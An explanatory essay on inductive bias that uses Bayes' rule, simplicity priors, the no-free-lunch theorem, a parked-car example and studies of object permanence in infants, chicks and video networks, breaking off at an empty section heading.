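# Inductive bias and the choice between models that fit the past equally well: the parked car and the learning of reward

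## Why fit to past data cannot choose between models

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one model over another apart from how well each fits the data. The term belongs to machine learning, the study of programs that improve with data, but the problem behind it goes back at least to David Hume, who asked in 1748 what could justify expecting past patterns to continue. A learner is any person, animal or program that forms expectations from data. A model is a description of how the observations come about, which the learner can use to predict the next one. Two models may give the same account of everything the learner has observed but different predictions for the next observation, so the learner needs something other than the observations to choose between them.

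Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, give a small example. A program has to learn which blocks stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube, which stays, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. It might conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not, or that cubes are stable and spheres are not. A small blue sphere would show which rule is right, since it should stay put if colour determines stability and roll off if shape does. Ten thousand more blue cubes and red spheres would not help, because both rules fit them equally well. Most people pick shape at once because they already know that round things roll, not because of anything in the two examples.

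### Bayes' rule and a ratio of one

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes it clear why more of the same data is useless here. The rule has two ingredients. The prior is the probability a learner gives a model before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the model is true. For two rival models A and B and data D, the odds form of the rule is:

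posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

The left-hand side is how many times more probable A is than B once the data are in.

Yudkowsky (2016) uses a medical test as an example in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the odds to 3:4. A second positive result, if independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9:4. Two doctors who start with different priors will end up close together if they see enough results, provided neither starts at zero or certainty.

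If the test instead came back positive for 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, the likelihood ratio would be 1. The odds would be 1:4 both before and after the result, and repeating the test would not change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states the general point that evidence affects the comparison of two hypotheses only through the likelihood ratio. Two models fit the past data equally well when they give it the same probability. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the data leave the prior odds between the models unchanged.

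This result fixes only the odds between the two models, so the probability of each can still change. In the block example, a model on which every block stays put loses all its probability when the red sphere rolls off, and the colour and shape models gain probability in proportion to their priors. The result also holds only for data to which both models give the same probability. A driver's memory of where she parked fits both a car that is still there and one that somebody has since towed. She can find out which is true by looking at the street, but not by going over the memory again.

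### Bias as a direction for learning

The word "bias" can be confusing because it has two meanings. In statistics it means that errors fall in the same direction on average, as with kitchen scales that add twenty grams to everything. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Inductive Bias*, distinguishes this from inductive bias, which directs how a learner changes its mind. A statistician may accept some statistical bias in exchange for another advantage but never wants it for its own sake. An inductive bias is good or bad depending on whether the world is the way the bias leads the learner to expect.

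His example is an urn of ten balls, red and white, from which someone draws without putting any back. Ann knows that the urn holds five of each colour. Ben believes that whoever filled it picked a number at random between 0 and 1 and used it as the chance of red for every ball. Both put the chance that the first ball is red at 50%. Then the first three balls drawn are all red. Ann now puts the chance of another red at 2/7, because only two of the remaining seven balls are red. Ben puts it at 4/5, because a run of reds suggests that the number was high. The same three draws lower Ann's estimate and raise Ben's, though both have calculated correctly. A third person, certain that each ball had an independent one-in-four chance of being red, learns nothing from the draws and keeps her estimate at one in four.

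Inductive bias also differs from prejudice, although both involve judgement before evidence. Prejudice in the everyday sense is usually an unfair opinion, often of people, that its holder protects from correction. Ann and Ben both change their minds readily, and they can do so only because they began with some idea of how the urn was filled. The nearest thing to prejudice in Bayes' rule is a prior of exactly zero. Zero times any likelihood ratio is zero, so no evidence can raise the probability of a model with that prior.

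### Where a bias can lie

Most learners, unlike Ann and Ben, could not write their biases down as priors. Gordon and desJardins start from a definition that does not involve probabilities. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined a bias as any basis for choosing between generalizations other than their consistency with the examples.

Some of a learner's bias lies in which models it can represent. Suppose the program in the block example records size and colour but not shape. It cannot represent the shape model, so it will settle on colour and get the first blue sphere wrong. Leaving out shape has the same effect as giving the shape model a prior of zero, though the programmer may only have meant to save space. Gordon and desJardins call such a bias strong when it leaves few models to consider and correct when the true model is among them. A strong, correct bias helps a great deal, but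 a learner with a strong, incorrect bias cannot reach the true model until someone changes the representation.

The order of search matters too. If the program has all three features, tries rules about colour before rules about shape, and stops at the first rule that fits, it will report the colour rule. Swapping two lines of its code would make it report the shape rule from the same two blocks.

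The bias is harder to find in a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts the weights at random values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on the examples. Many settings of the weights may fit the examples equally well but give different answers elsewhere. Which setting the training reaches depends on how engineers wired the network, where the weights began and how the procedure takes its steps. The resulting preference can be one that nobody intended or even knows about. Some of the bias is in the wiring before training begins. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that when language models with random weights continued sequences of numbers, they favoured continuations that left the whole sequence easy to describe.

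### Description length and the simplicity prior

The best-known bias that people write down as a prior is Occam's razor, a preference for simple models. A model's description length is the number of bits needed to state it in a chosen language. A simplicity prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit, so a model that takes ten more bits to state than its rival starts at odds of 1 to 1,024. Description length depends on the language, so *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats the choice of language as part of the inductive bias.

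A low prior does limited harm once the data begin to separate the models. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out the bound. Take a learner that predicts by averaging over all its models, each weighted by its current probability. At every step, charge the learner for its surprise: minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. Charge each model in the same way. On any sequence of observations, the learner's total charge exceeds that of a given model by at most

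$$-\log_2(\text{the model's prior})$$

The learner's probability for the whole sequence is a sum over models. One term of that sum is a given model's prior times the probability that model assigns to the sequence, so the sum is at least as large as that term. If the model's prior is 1/1,024, the learner's total surprise therefore exceeds the model's by at most ten bits, however long the sequence runs. If the prior is zero, there is no bound. Bits of surprise also don't measure the harm an error does to a learner who has already acted on it.

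When two rules fit the data equally well, a learner that prefers the simpler one can go badly wrong. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) label each of the sixteen four-digit binary strings with its own first digit. The learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, all labeled 0. Both "the label is the first digit" and "the label is always 0" fit these strings perfectly. The second rule is probably shorter, though Lattimore and Hutter note that the choice of language can matter a good deal with strings this short. A learner that chooses the second rule gets all eight remaining strings wrong. If a coin toss for each string had decided whether the learner saw it, the learner would very likely have chosen the true rule, because it would almost certainly have seen strings beginning with 1.

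### No free lunch

A learner that tries to avoid bias by giving every possible rule the same weight cannot use past data to predict cases it hasn't seen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to predict what 0 gives. There are 19¹⁶ rules that fit these observations, about 288 quintillion, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. The learner therefore assigns each answer a probability of 1/19, just as it did before it saw any data. The obvious guess is that the rule returns its input unchanged, so 0 gives 0. But x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits the three observations equally well and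 turns 0 into 9.

The no-free-lunch theorem extends this to every way of learning. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learning methods there are, loosely speaking, as many target functions (true rules that a learner is trying to find) on which the first does better as on which the second does. He counts only errors on cases outside the training data. He gives the surprising example that, by this count, choosing the method that does worst on held-back data is as good as choosing the one that does best, which is the standard practice known as cross-validation. When every answer is yes or no, any method averages 50% on unseen cases across all target functions.

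The No Free Lunch theorem applies to performance averaged over all possible target functions, with equal weight on each. People often cite it for the claim that no one model can be best at everything, which *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) calls a misreading. In that post's paraphrase, the theorem means that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions.

The usual reply is that the world is not a uniform draw from all possible functions. Lattimore and Hutter point out that if it were, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Goldblum and colleagues tested this reply by using trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, counting the size of the network as part of the compressed description. Labels drawn uniformly could almost never be compressed much, since at most one string in 512 can be shortened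 by ten bits or more. Yet the labels of most of the tabular datasets shrank well below their original length. The labels of two standard image datasets did too, and for these the researchers could reject a uniform draw with extremely high confidence.

That seems to me a good answer to anyone who concludes from the theorem that all learning methods are equally good in practice.

Past data cannot justify an inductive bias. Past datasets were compressible, but expecting the next one to be compressible is another prediction about an unseen case. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by repeating their count with whole learning problems in place of single numbers. However many problems a learner has already solved, each possible next problem follows in equally many of the possible continuations. Evolution cannot justify a bias either. In their toy version, equal numbers of creatures are born with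 each possible rule. The creatures face one test a day, and only those that answer correctly survive. After three days, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day's test.

Sterkenburg gives another argument, due to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that needs no averaging. For any program that predicts the next binary digit of a sequence by giving a probability to 0 and to 1, we can construct a sequence that it never comes to predict well. At each step, we run the program and write down a digit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence follows a definite rule, so another program could predict it perfectly. Nobody expects to meet such a contrived sequence in practice, but its existence means that every learner we could actually run fails on some sequence that another could predict. The failure matters only if the learner is used on sequences of that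 kind. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, expresses this as a degree of alignment between a learning method and the actual distribution of targets, which governs how well the method generalizes.

### Learning about reward

Some learners use their models to act as well as to predict. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of something. Reward is the number that an agent's designers built it to make large, or the quantity that an observer thinks a person's actions serve. In reinforcement learning, an agent uses the rewards that followed its past actions to learn which actions will bring more. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer infers the reward from someone's behaviour.

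Several models of what a reward depends on can fit the same record of past rewards, and several accounts of what a person wants can fit the same record of their choices. If two models of either kind have always assigned the same probability to the data, more data of the same kind won't change the odds between them, and the agent will act on whichever one its inductive bias favours.

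## The parked car: four models of where it is

A driver leaves her car in bay 7 of a garage every evening and comes back for it in the morning. She has done this a hundred times, and each time she has found the car in bay 7. Tonight she has parked there again and gone upstairs, where she can't see it. She would say that she knows where the car is. But her hundred mornings fit several models of how a parked car behaves, including these four:

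| Model | How the car behaves | When an observation could first separate the model from A |
|---|---|---|
| A | It stays where she leaves it until something moves it. | |
| B | It ceases to exist whenever nothing observes it and returns when something does. | Never |
| C | It stays where she leaves it until morning 101 and is then gone. | On morning 101 |
| D | It is in bay 7 every morning, wherever she leaves it. | The morning after she parks in another bay |

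If we ignore theft for now, each of these models gives probability 1 to her finding the car in bay 7 on all hundred mornings. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is therefore 1, and her odds between them are the same as before the first morning.

She can test D whenever she likes. If she parks in bay 12 tonight, the car will be in bay 12 tomorrow if A is true and in bay 7 if D is true. If she relies on the wrong model, she will have to walk five bays to her car. Her hundred mornings could not separate the two models because she had always parked in the same bay. D would give the right forecast in a garage that employed a night attendant to return each car to the bay printed on its permit, though it sounds absurd for an ordinary garage. A new customer who always used her own bay could not tell from her mornings alone which kind of garage she was in.

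She cannot test C before morning 101, because A and C predict the same result for bay 12 and for every other experiment she could run before then. On that morning a single look will distinguish them, but if C is true, she will find the bay empty when she is already late for work.

No experiment can distinguish A from B. If she creeps downstairs to check, then under B the car returns in time for her to see it. If she leaves a camera running, then under B the car stays, because the camera is observing it.

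### Persistence as an assumption

Most people believe A without ever having chosen it. The assumption is easier to see in a computer program, because a programmer has to write it in. *The Logic of Persistence* (Kautz, 1986) introduces the problem with a parked car. Kautz, in his office, can infer that his car is in the parking lot because he left it there that morning. The paper is about the frame problem, which is how to describe a changing world so that a program can work out which facts an action leaves unchanged. A program that knows only "the car was in the lot at nine" and "he walked to his office" can't conclude anything about where the car is at noon unless somebody adds the assumption that cars stay put when their owners walk away.

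A general preference for as little change as possible is too vague. Kautz takes an example from earlier work by Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott. A gun is loaded at time 1, and somebody fires it at John at time 3. We want to conclude that John is dead at time 4, which requires assuming that the gun stayed loaded in between. But suppose the gun somehow became unloaded at time 2 and John survived. This story also contains only one change, the unloading instead of John's death. Both stories fit what we know, and we can't choose between them by counting changes.

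One remedy is to assume that every fact persists for as long as it can. The gun then stays loaded until somebody fires it, and John dies. But when the driver comes down at eight and finds bay 7 empty, the same assumption means she must conclude that the thief drove off just before she arrived. Logicians call this the stolen car problem. She avoids it if she instead treats theft as equally likely at any hour of the night, because she then can't infer the hour from the empty bay. "Things stay as they are" can therefore describe several inductive biases, which lead to different conclusions only when the car has gone.

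### Twelve extra bits

Suppose that, in some language for describing cars, A takes 10 bits to state and C takes 22. C is longer because it contains everything in A and then adds an exception. Seven of the twelve extra bits could name the morning, since seven bits are enough to pick out one of 128, and the other five could state what happens then. Under a simplicity prior, the odds of A to C are

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{100 mornings})}{P(C \mid \text{100 mornings})} = \frac{2^{-10}}{2^{-22}} \times 1 = 2^{12} = 4096$$

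The 1 is the likelihood ratio, so the odds were 4096 to 1 before the first morning and are 4096 to 1 after the hundredth. (A language with a short word for vanishing on morning 101 could reverse them.)

A hundred mornings with the car in its bay give the driver no new reason to prefer A to C, but they do count against models of C's kind as a group. There are 128 of these, one for each morning on which the car might vanish. Each has 1/4096 of A's weight, so together they start with 1/32 of it. Each time the driver finds the car, she can rule out one of them. After a hundred mornings, 28 are left, with about 1/146 of A's weight between them. She therefore has good reason to be more confident than before that the car won't vanish on some preset morning.

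The post *regularity bias in solomonoff transformers and evolution* describes the same preference on a much larger scale. A simplicity prior gives less weight to worlds in which the laws of physics suddenly change, because such worlds are more complex to describe. Our whole record of physics fits a world in which the change is still to come.

### The chance of finding the car on morning 101

To assign a probability to the car being in bay 7 tomorrow morning, a learner needs a prior over whole sequences of mornings. Suppose two learners, Frank and Laura, have both seen the driver's records but know nothing else about cars. Each morning the car is either in bay 7 or not, so there are 2¹⁰¹ possible records of 101 mornings, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

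Frank wants to be fair, so he gives every record the same prior. After a hundred mornings with the car present, only two of his records remain, one with the car there on morning 101 and one with it missing. Both started with the same prior, so Frank puts the chance of finding the car that morning at 1/2.

Laura assumes that the car has the same chance *p* of being there every morning. She doesn't know what *p* is, so she begins by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. To find the probability of *n* mornings in a row with the car present, she averages *p*ⁿ over all these values:

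$$\int_0^1 p^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

This gives 1/101 for a hundred mornings in a row and 1/102 for a hundred and one. The chance of finding the car on morning 101, given the first hundred, is the second figure divided by the first:

$$\frac{1/102}{1/101} = \frac{101}{102} \approx 99\%$$

This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession. Under the rule, if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ben used the same prior for the urn, so after three red balls he put the chance of a fourth at 4/5.

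Frank and Laura both said 1/2 before the first morning, so asking about one day could not have told them apart. They differ in whether what they see one morning changes their forecast for the next. Each time the car is there, Laura gives more weight to high values of *p*, which raises her forecast that it will be there tomorrow. Frank's prior makes every morning independent of the others, as if he were certain that the toss of a fair coin decides each morning whether the car is there. He would also have said 1/2 after a hundred empty bays, or after any mixture of mornings with and without the car.

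Frank has a maximum-entropy prior, which spreads probability as evenly as possible. *Inductive Bias* notes that a learner with such a prior learns nothing, not even anything false. Frank gets one bit of surprise every morning, a hundred bits in all. Laura's total is the base-2 logarithm of 101, or about 6.7 bits, and three of those bits come in the first week.

Frank would have come to forecast as Laura does if he had given her prior just 1% of the weight and his own 99%. After *n* mornings with the car present, the likelihood ratio in favour of Laura's prior is 2ⁿ/(*n* + 1). By the eleventh morning that is about 171, enough to outweigh the initial odds of 99 to 1 against her prior, and from then on his forecasts would move closer to hers. In the discussion below *Inductive Bias*, Yudkowsky points out that a mixture of priors over sequences is itself a prior, and that it can learn whatever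 its parts can, though it needs slightly more evidence.

Laura's prior also has limits. It gives the same weight to every record with the same number of absences, whatever their order, so only the count can affect her forecast. Suppose the driver's brother borrows the car every Saturday night and the bay is empty every Sunday. After ten weeks, Laura has seen the car on 60 mornings out of 70 and puts the chance for the next morning at 61/72, or about 85%. Her forecast is about the same for a Sunday as for a Monday, and she will not find the weekly pattern however long she watches.

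She also never becomes confident that the car will go on being there indefinitely. After the hundred mornings in bay 7, she gives it a 101/201 chance, about even, of being there on every one of the next hundred, and the chance falls towards zero over longer stretches. A learner who weighed only A and C under the simplicity prior would put the chance for tomorrow at 4096/4097, about 99.98%. If the car were there on morning 101, that learner would expect it to stay until something moved it. The records are the same in each case, so the forecasts of 50%, 99% and 99.98% differ only because the priors do.

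### Theft and the evidence of other cars

In *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?* (1990), the philosopher Jonathan Vogel builds a well-known puzzle on the worry that a parked car has been stolen. He imagines that you parked your car on Avenue A a few hours ago and remember exactly where. Most people would say that you know where it is. Yet thieves take hundreds of cars every day in American cities, and many people would hesitate to say you know that nobody has stolen yours. These two answers are hard to reconcile, because if the car is on Avenue A, then nobody has driven it away. The claim that people hesitate over is therefore at least as probable as the one they readily accept.

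Vogel compares the car owner to someone who holds a ticket in a fair lottery. The ticket will almost certainly lose, but it would not be abnormal for it to win. There is even a little statistical evidence that it will win, since some ticket has to. Any reason the holder has to think his ticket will lose also applies equally to every other ticket.

On A, the car stays put until something moves it, and a thief can move it, so theft is compatible with A in a way that C is not. To forecast with A, the driver therefore needs an estimate of how often such things happen, and her own record is a poor guide to that. If thieves took one car in a hundred each night, she would still have had a 37% chance of a hundred mornings without a theft. If they took one in 50,000, the chance would have been 99.8%, so her record favours the lower rate by less than three to one.

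Records of other cars are far more informative. Suppose that 10,000 drivers park in similar garages in her city and that thieves took 73 of their cars last year. Those 73 thefts occurred over 3.65 million car-nights, a rate of one per 50,000. Laura's rule, applied to the driver's car alone, gives a 1/102 chance that the car will be missing tomorrow. At that nightly rate, the 10,000 drivers would have lost about a hundred cars a night.

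Adding theft to A does not change the odds between A and C, provided that C includes the same risk of theft up to morning 100. But it shows that twelve bits was too few. Suppose the driver comes down on morning 101 and the bay is empty. Odds of 4096 to 1 gave C a prior chance of about 1 in 4,000, while the chance of a theft last night was 1 in 50,000. C would now be about twelve times as probable as theft, which no driver would or should believe.

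The mistake was to count bits as if the driver's car were the only one in the world. If C instead describes all the world's cars, with one vanishing on its hundred-and-first morning, it has to specify which one, and picking one car out of a billion takes about 30 bits. C is then 42 bits longer than A, and the odds against it are about 4.4 trillion to 1. If the driver finds the bay empty, the odds favour theft over C by roughly 88 million to 1, so she should call the police. She could avoid the extra 30 bits by supposing that every car vanishes on its hundred-and-first morning, but other drivers' experience has already refuted that.

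Everything the driver knows about other cars counts as inductive bias relative to her own hundred mornings. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) notes that this sense of "bias" is limited. A choice can be biased relative to one set of data yet unbiased by a standard that includes the learner's other knowledge, provided that knowledge reflects real differences between the models. Much of the driver's bias is knowledge of this kind, learned from other observations, but those observations cannot account for all of it. A version of C that names her car and tomorrow's date fits every observation anyone has made of any car, and only a preference for shorter descriptions counts against it.

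### False models and models not worth considering

The driver has not yet refuted any of the four models, but she is right to ignore at least two of them. A model is false if it misdescribes the world. It is not worth considering if it is too improbable, given what is at stake, to justify the trouble. The second judgement depends on the learner's situation as well as on the world, and it can be correct even if the model turns out to be true. If the car does vanish on morning 101, the driver will have been wrong about the car but not unreasonable in ignoring C.

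Vogel's paper begins with a dispute that depends on this difference. The philosopher Fred Dretske imagined a father who takes his son to the zoo and tells him that the animals in a pen are zebras. Dretske thought the father does not know that they aren't mules cleverly painted by the zoo, because painted mules would look just the same, so what he sees does not count against them. Dretske agreed that the idea was not very plausible, but he was asking whether the father knows it to be false. Vogel replies that the father has other evidence, since he knows that zoos generally show real animals and that painting a mule would be a great deal of trouble. Vogel then imagines a driver who stops by the road in ranch country and sees a striped animal in a pen. It looks exactly like the ones in the zoo, but she has no such background knowledge, and Vogel doubts that she could know it to be a zebra.

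In terms of Bayes' rule, Dretske is right that the likelihood ratio between zebras and well-painted mules is 1, and Vogel is right that the father's prior odds can still strongly favor zebras. They disagree about whether such odds are enough for knowledge, but the father needs only the odds and the stakes to decide what to do.

Suppose the driver could pay $40 to have a rental car standing by tomorrow in case C is true. At odds of 4096 to 1 against C, this would be worth paying only if missing the morning would cost her more than $163,880. At 4.4 trillion to 1, missing it would have to cost her about $176 trillion, which is more than the whole world produces in a year, so she can ignore C.

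Deciding whether to run a test takes a similar calculation. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the AI researcher Michael Cohen gives a rule of thumb. If one hypothesis is a billion times as likely as another and an agent cares only about its next five rewards, it shouldn't bother to find out which is true. It should find out if the two are comparably plausible, the test is easy and it will be acting for a long time. D is easy to test, since the driver only has to park in bay 12 once. In an ordinary garage she still has no reason to bother, but on her first night in a garage with an attendant, she should either test D or ask him.

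Ignoring a model is also different from giving it a prior of zero. The driver doesn't think about C on her way downstairs, but enough evidence could convince her of it. If cars all over the city began to vanish on their hundred-and-first mornings, in front of witnesses, the odds against C would soon fall. If she had given C a prior of zero, no evidence could make her believe it, and she would have to keep explaining the disappearances some other way, such as theft.

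### A car that exists only when observed

No evidence of that sort could turn up for B. B is also more complicated than it may look, because it has to agree with A in every observation. When the driver comes down in the morning, the engine is cold and the rainwater has dried on the hood. One tire has a slow leak and is a little flatter than it was last night. If the car did not exist overnight, something has to explain how the tire lost air. Under B, the car must return in exactly the state it would have reached if it had stood in the bay all night, and the only way to work out that state is to use A. A full statement of B therefore contains a full statement of A, plus a clause saying that the car vanishes and returns.

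The clause also has to state what counts as an observation. Suppose the garage has a weight sensor under bay 7 that keeps a log all night. If the sensor counts as an observer, the car exists for as long as the sensor is running. It is then hard to see why the concrete under the tires should not count too, and the car never gets a chance to vanish. If the sensor does not count, it has to go on registering the weight of a car that isn't there. A version of B on which the sensor read zero overnight would be shorter, but one look at the log could refute it. (Experiments on hidden objects are about expectations of this testable kind.)

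If the extra clause takes 15 bits, the odds are 32,768 to 1 in favor of A over B, and they will never change. The choice between A and C, however, will be settled on morning 101.

Some philosophers would deny that A and B can be given separate odds. Verificationism, a doctrine associated with the Vienna Circle of the 1920s and 1930s, ties the meaning of a factual statement to the observations that would count for or against it. Since no observation could separate A from B, a verificationist concludes that they are one claim in two wordings. This view fits the way a learner averages predictions, because A and B always contribute the same forecast and moving weight from one to the other never changes the average. Cohen takes a similar view of two accounts of where an agent's reward comes from. He told Hear This Idea that "you should say they're both equally correct" as long as the agent never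 does anything that would make their predictions differ.

A realist holds that there is a fact about whether the car is in the bay at three in the morning, whether or not anyone could find it out. A and B give opposite answers, so at most one of them is true. The realist prefers A because it lacks the extra clause. The usual defence of simplicity, that simple models have predicted well, does not support this preference, because B would have predicted exactly as well as A. The bound on a learner's surprise does not support it either, because the bound concerns only predictions. The realist therefore has to believe that the shorter description is more likely to be true even where no prediction will ever depend on it.

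Verificationists have trouble explaining what it means for the car to be in bay 7 at three in the morning with nobody there. Their natural answer is that anyone who went to look would see it. But nobody looks that night, and what someone would have seen is no easier to observe than the car.

The question can affect what someone should do. A collector might own the last surviving car of some model and want it to exist at every hour, whether or not anyone sees it. If A is true, it will do so without help. If B is true, he should pay a guard to look at it all night, because the guard's gaze keeps it in existence. The guard would see a car in either case, so the collector could never find out whether he had wasted his money. A verificationist would say that his wish, as he states it, has no content beyond what somebody might observe. A realist would say that the wish makes sense and that, at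 odds of 32,768 to 1, he can probably do without the guard. The driver can ignore B without losing anything, because she only wants to get to work.

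## Hidden objects: what infants and video models expect

No experiment could refute the model in which the driver's car vanishes whenever nobody is looking, but we can test a cruder version in which hidden objects stop existing. If that version were true, a hidden object could not block other objects.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that young infants start out with something like the cruder version. He noticed that babies younger than about nine months don't try to lift a cloth off a toy they have just seen someone cover, though they can lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that for them an object out of sight no longer exists. But their failure to search would fit equally well if they fully expected the toy to be under the cloth and couldn't yet perform one action in order to make another possible.

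### The rotating screen

In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) describe a test that requires no searching. Twenty-one infants, on average five months and twelve days old, sat on a parent's lap in front of a wooden screen hinged to the floor. The screen swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants looked at it for half as long as they had at first. An experimenter then stood a yellow box behind the screen, which the infants could see until the screen rose and hid it.

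In the possible event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the box, and swung back. In the impossible event, it went on through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were no longer there, and then returned to reveal the box standing where it had been. (The experimenters managed this with a one-way mirror and a second, identical screen that had no box behind it.)

An infant for whom the hidden box no longer exists should look longer at the possible event, because its shorter swing is new to her and she has already seen the full swing many times. An infant who expects the box to stop the screen should look longer at the impossible event. The infants looked longer at the impossible event in all three pairs of trials. If the type of event had made no difference, a gap in looking time at least as large as the one observed would have occurred about four times in 10,000.

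The result suggests that the infants expected both that the box would stay where it was and that one solid thing would not pass through another. This inference assumes that infants look longer at what surprises them.

### Familiarity and interest

To check whether the infants just liked the longer swing, Baillargeon and her co-authors showed both swings to 22 other infants with the box to one side, out of the screen's path. Both swings were now possible, and the infants showed no overall preference. Those who saw the full swing first did look longer at it, but only in the first pair of trials.

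Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, raised a different objection. Infants sometimes prefer what they already know, and in the 1985 experiment the impossible event contained the familiar movement. To test this explanation, the researchers repeatedly showed each of 36 infants one of three events: a full swing with no block, a short swing up to a block, or a full swing that seemed to pass through a block. Every infant then watched all three, along with a short swing with no block. Each of the three events was familiar to some infants and new to others, so the researchers could separate the effect of familiarity from that of impossibility. Bogartz and his colleagues concluded that preferences for the novel and the familiar determined how long the infants looked.

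Defenders of the original result can point to the control condition, in which the box stood to one side. The infants in that condition were just as familiar with the full swing, yet they showed no overall preference for it. In *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*, Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) treat longer looking as evidence of an expectation only when an experiment has appropriate controls. This control makes it hard to explain the 1985 result by familiarity with the movement alone, but it does not rule out every preference for one whole display over another. The screen experiment is therefore weak evidence on its own.

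Experiments without a rotating screen also suggest that infants expect hidden objects to persist. In one, infants of two and a half months looked longer when an object went behind one screen and came out from behind another without crossing the gap. Luis Piloto and his co-authors at DeepMind later adapted this experiment for machines. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, found that infants of six and ten months expect a hidden object to follow a connected, unobstructed path. The younger infants they studied showed no expectation that the path would be smooth. Infants may therefore expect hidden things to persist well before they expect them to keep rolling in the same direction.

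### Chicks in a world where objects teleport

By five months, an infant has seen many things go behind others and come out again, so she could have learned from them what to expect of hidden objects. Nobody can raise an infant in a world where hidden objects jump from place to place, but researchers have raised chicks in one.

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in chambers with virtual scenes on the walls. A chick becomes attached to the first moving object it sees and tries to stay near it. Eight chicks spent their first four days with one virtual object and nothing that could hide it. When the object then moved behind one of two screens, all eight spent more of the first minute near the correct screen, although they had never seen anything hidden before.

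In a second experiment, four chicks grew up in a world where the object always came out from behind the same screen it had gone behind, and another four in a world where it always came out from behind the opposite screen. Each chick saw its pattern thousands of times. In the tests, the object went behind a screen and stayed there. All eight chicks waited mainly by that screen, including the four that had always seen the object come out from behind the other one.

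The driver's hundred mornings fit A and C equally well, but each teleportation was evidence against object permanence. The chicks still acted as if objects were permanent, much like a learner that had given teleportation a prior of zero. Wood and colleagues call object permanence a core inductive bias.

The experiment is small, with four chicks in each world. Its result also fits a simpler rule of going to where the object was last visible, which requires no expectation about hidden objects. Some trials in the first experiment count against this rule. In those trials, a screen slid in front of the object in the middle of the room and then appeared to carry it off to one side. Seven of the eight chicks went to the correct screen, even though they had last seen the object in the middle. But the tests in the teleporting world used only objects that moved behind screens on their own.

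Chicks raised with objects that move jerkily in plain view do worse on tests with hidden objects, so experience does have some effect. Even a bias present at hatching may come from a kind of data. Before an animal opens its eyes, waves of activity cross its retina in compact patches that move along connected paths. Wood and his co-authors suggest that the developing brain learns from these waves, which would serve as something like training videos of persisting objects.

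### A network that begins with objects

Researchers have adapted the infant method for video models, which are neural networks trained to predict missing or future parts of a video. The network receives two videos that match except that something impossible happens in one of them. Its surprise is its prediction error, the gap between what it predicted and what the video contained:

$$\text{score} = \text{error on the impossible video} - \text{error on the possible video}$$

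The network gets the pair right if the score is above zero, which it would manage half the time by chance.

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, used this method to test whether a network needs to start with objects. Their network, PLATO, stored a separate code for each object and predicted how each code would change. The researchers supplied the objects' outlines and labelled which was which from frame to frame, so PLATO did not have to find them. For comparison, they built a "flat" network that put the whole scene into a single code of the same total size. They trained both networks on computer-generated videos of objects rolling, falling, colliding and going out of view.

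The researchers made the impossible test videos by splicing together pieces of the possible ones. Every frame, and every pair of neighbouring frames, therefore appeared equally often in both kinds, so a network could not succeed by spotting one odd frame. The table gives each network's average accuracy over five training runs.

| What the impossible video violates | PLATO | Flat network |
|---|---|---|
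| Continuity: objects follow connected paths | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia: objects don't change direction without cause | 73% | 69% |
| Persistence: objects don't vanish when hidden | 68% | 51% |
| Solidity: objects don't pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Unchangeableness: objects keep features such as shape | 66% | 49% |

The flat network did no better than chance on persistence. PLATO did better, and without further training it also succeeded on another group's videos of the rotating screen, scoring 97% on one version and 79% on another. An untrained PLATO showed no effect, but training on about 28 hours of video was enough to produce one.

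Piloto and colleagues suspect that dividing a scene into objects steers a network towards rules that carry over to new scenes. In preliminary work, the gap between the two kinds of network was considerably smaller when the training videos were much more like the test videos. We should expect this, because an inductive bias matters most where the test goes beyond the training data.

### A network that has to find its own objects

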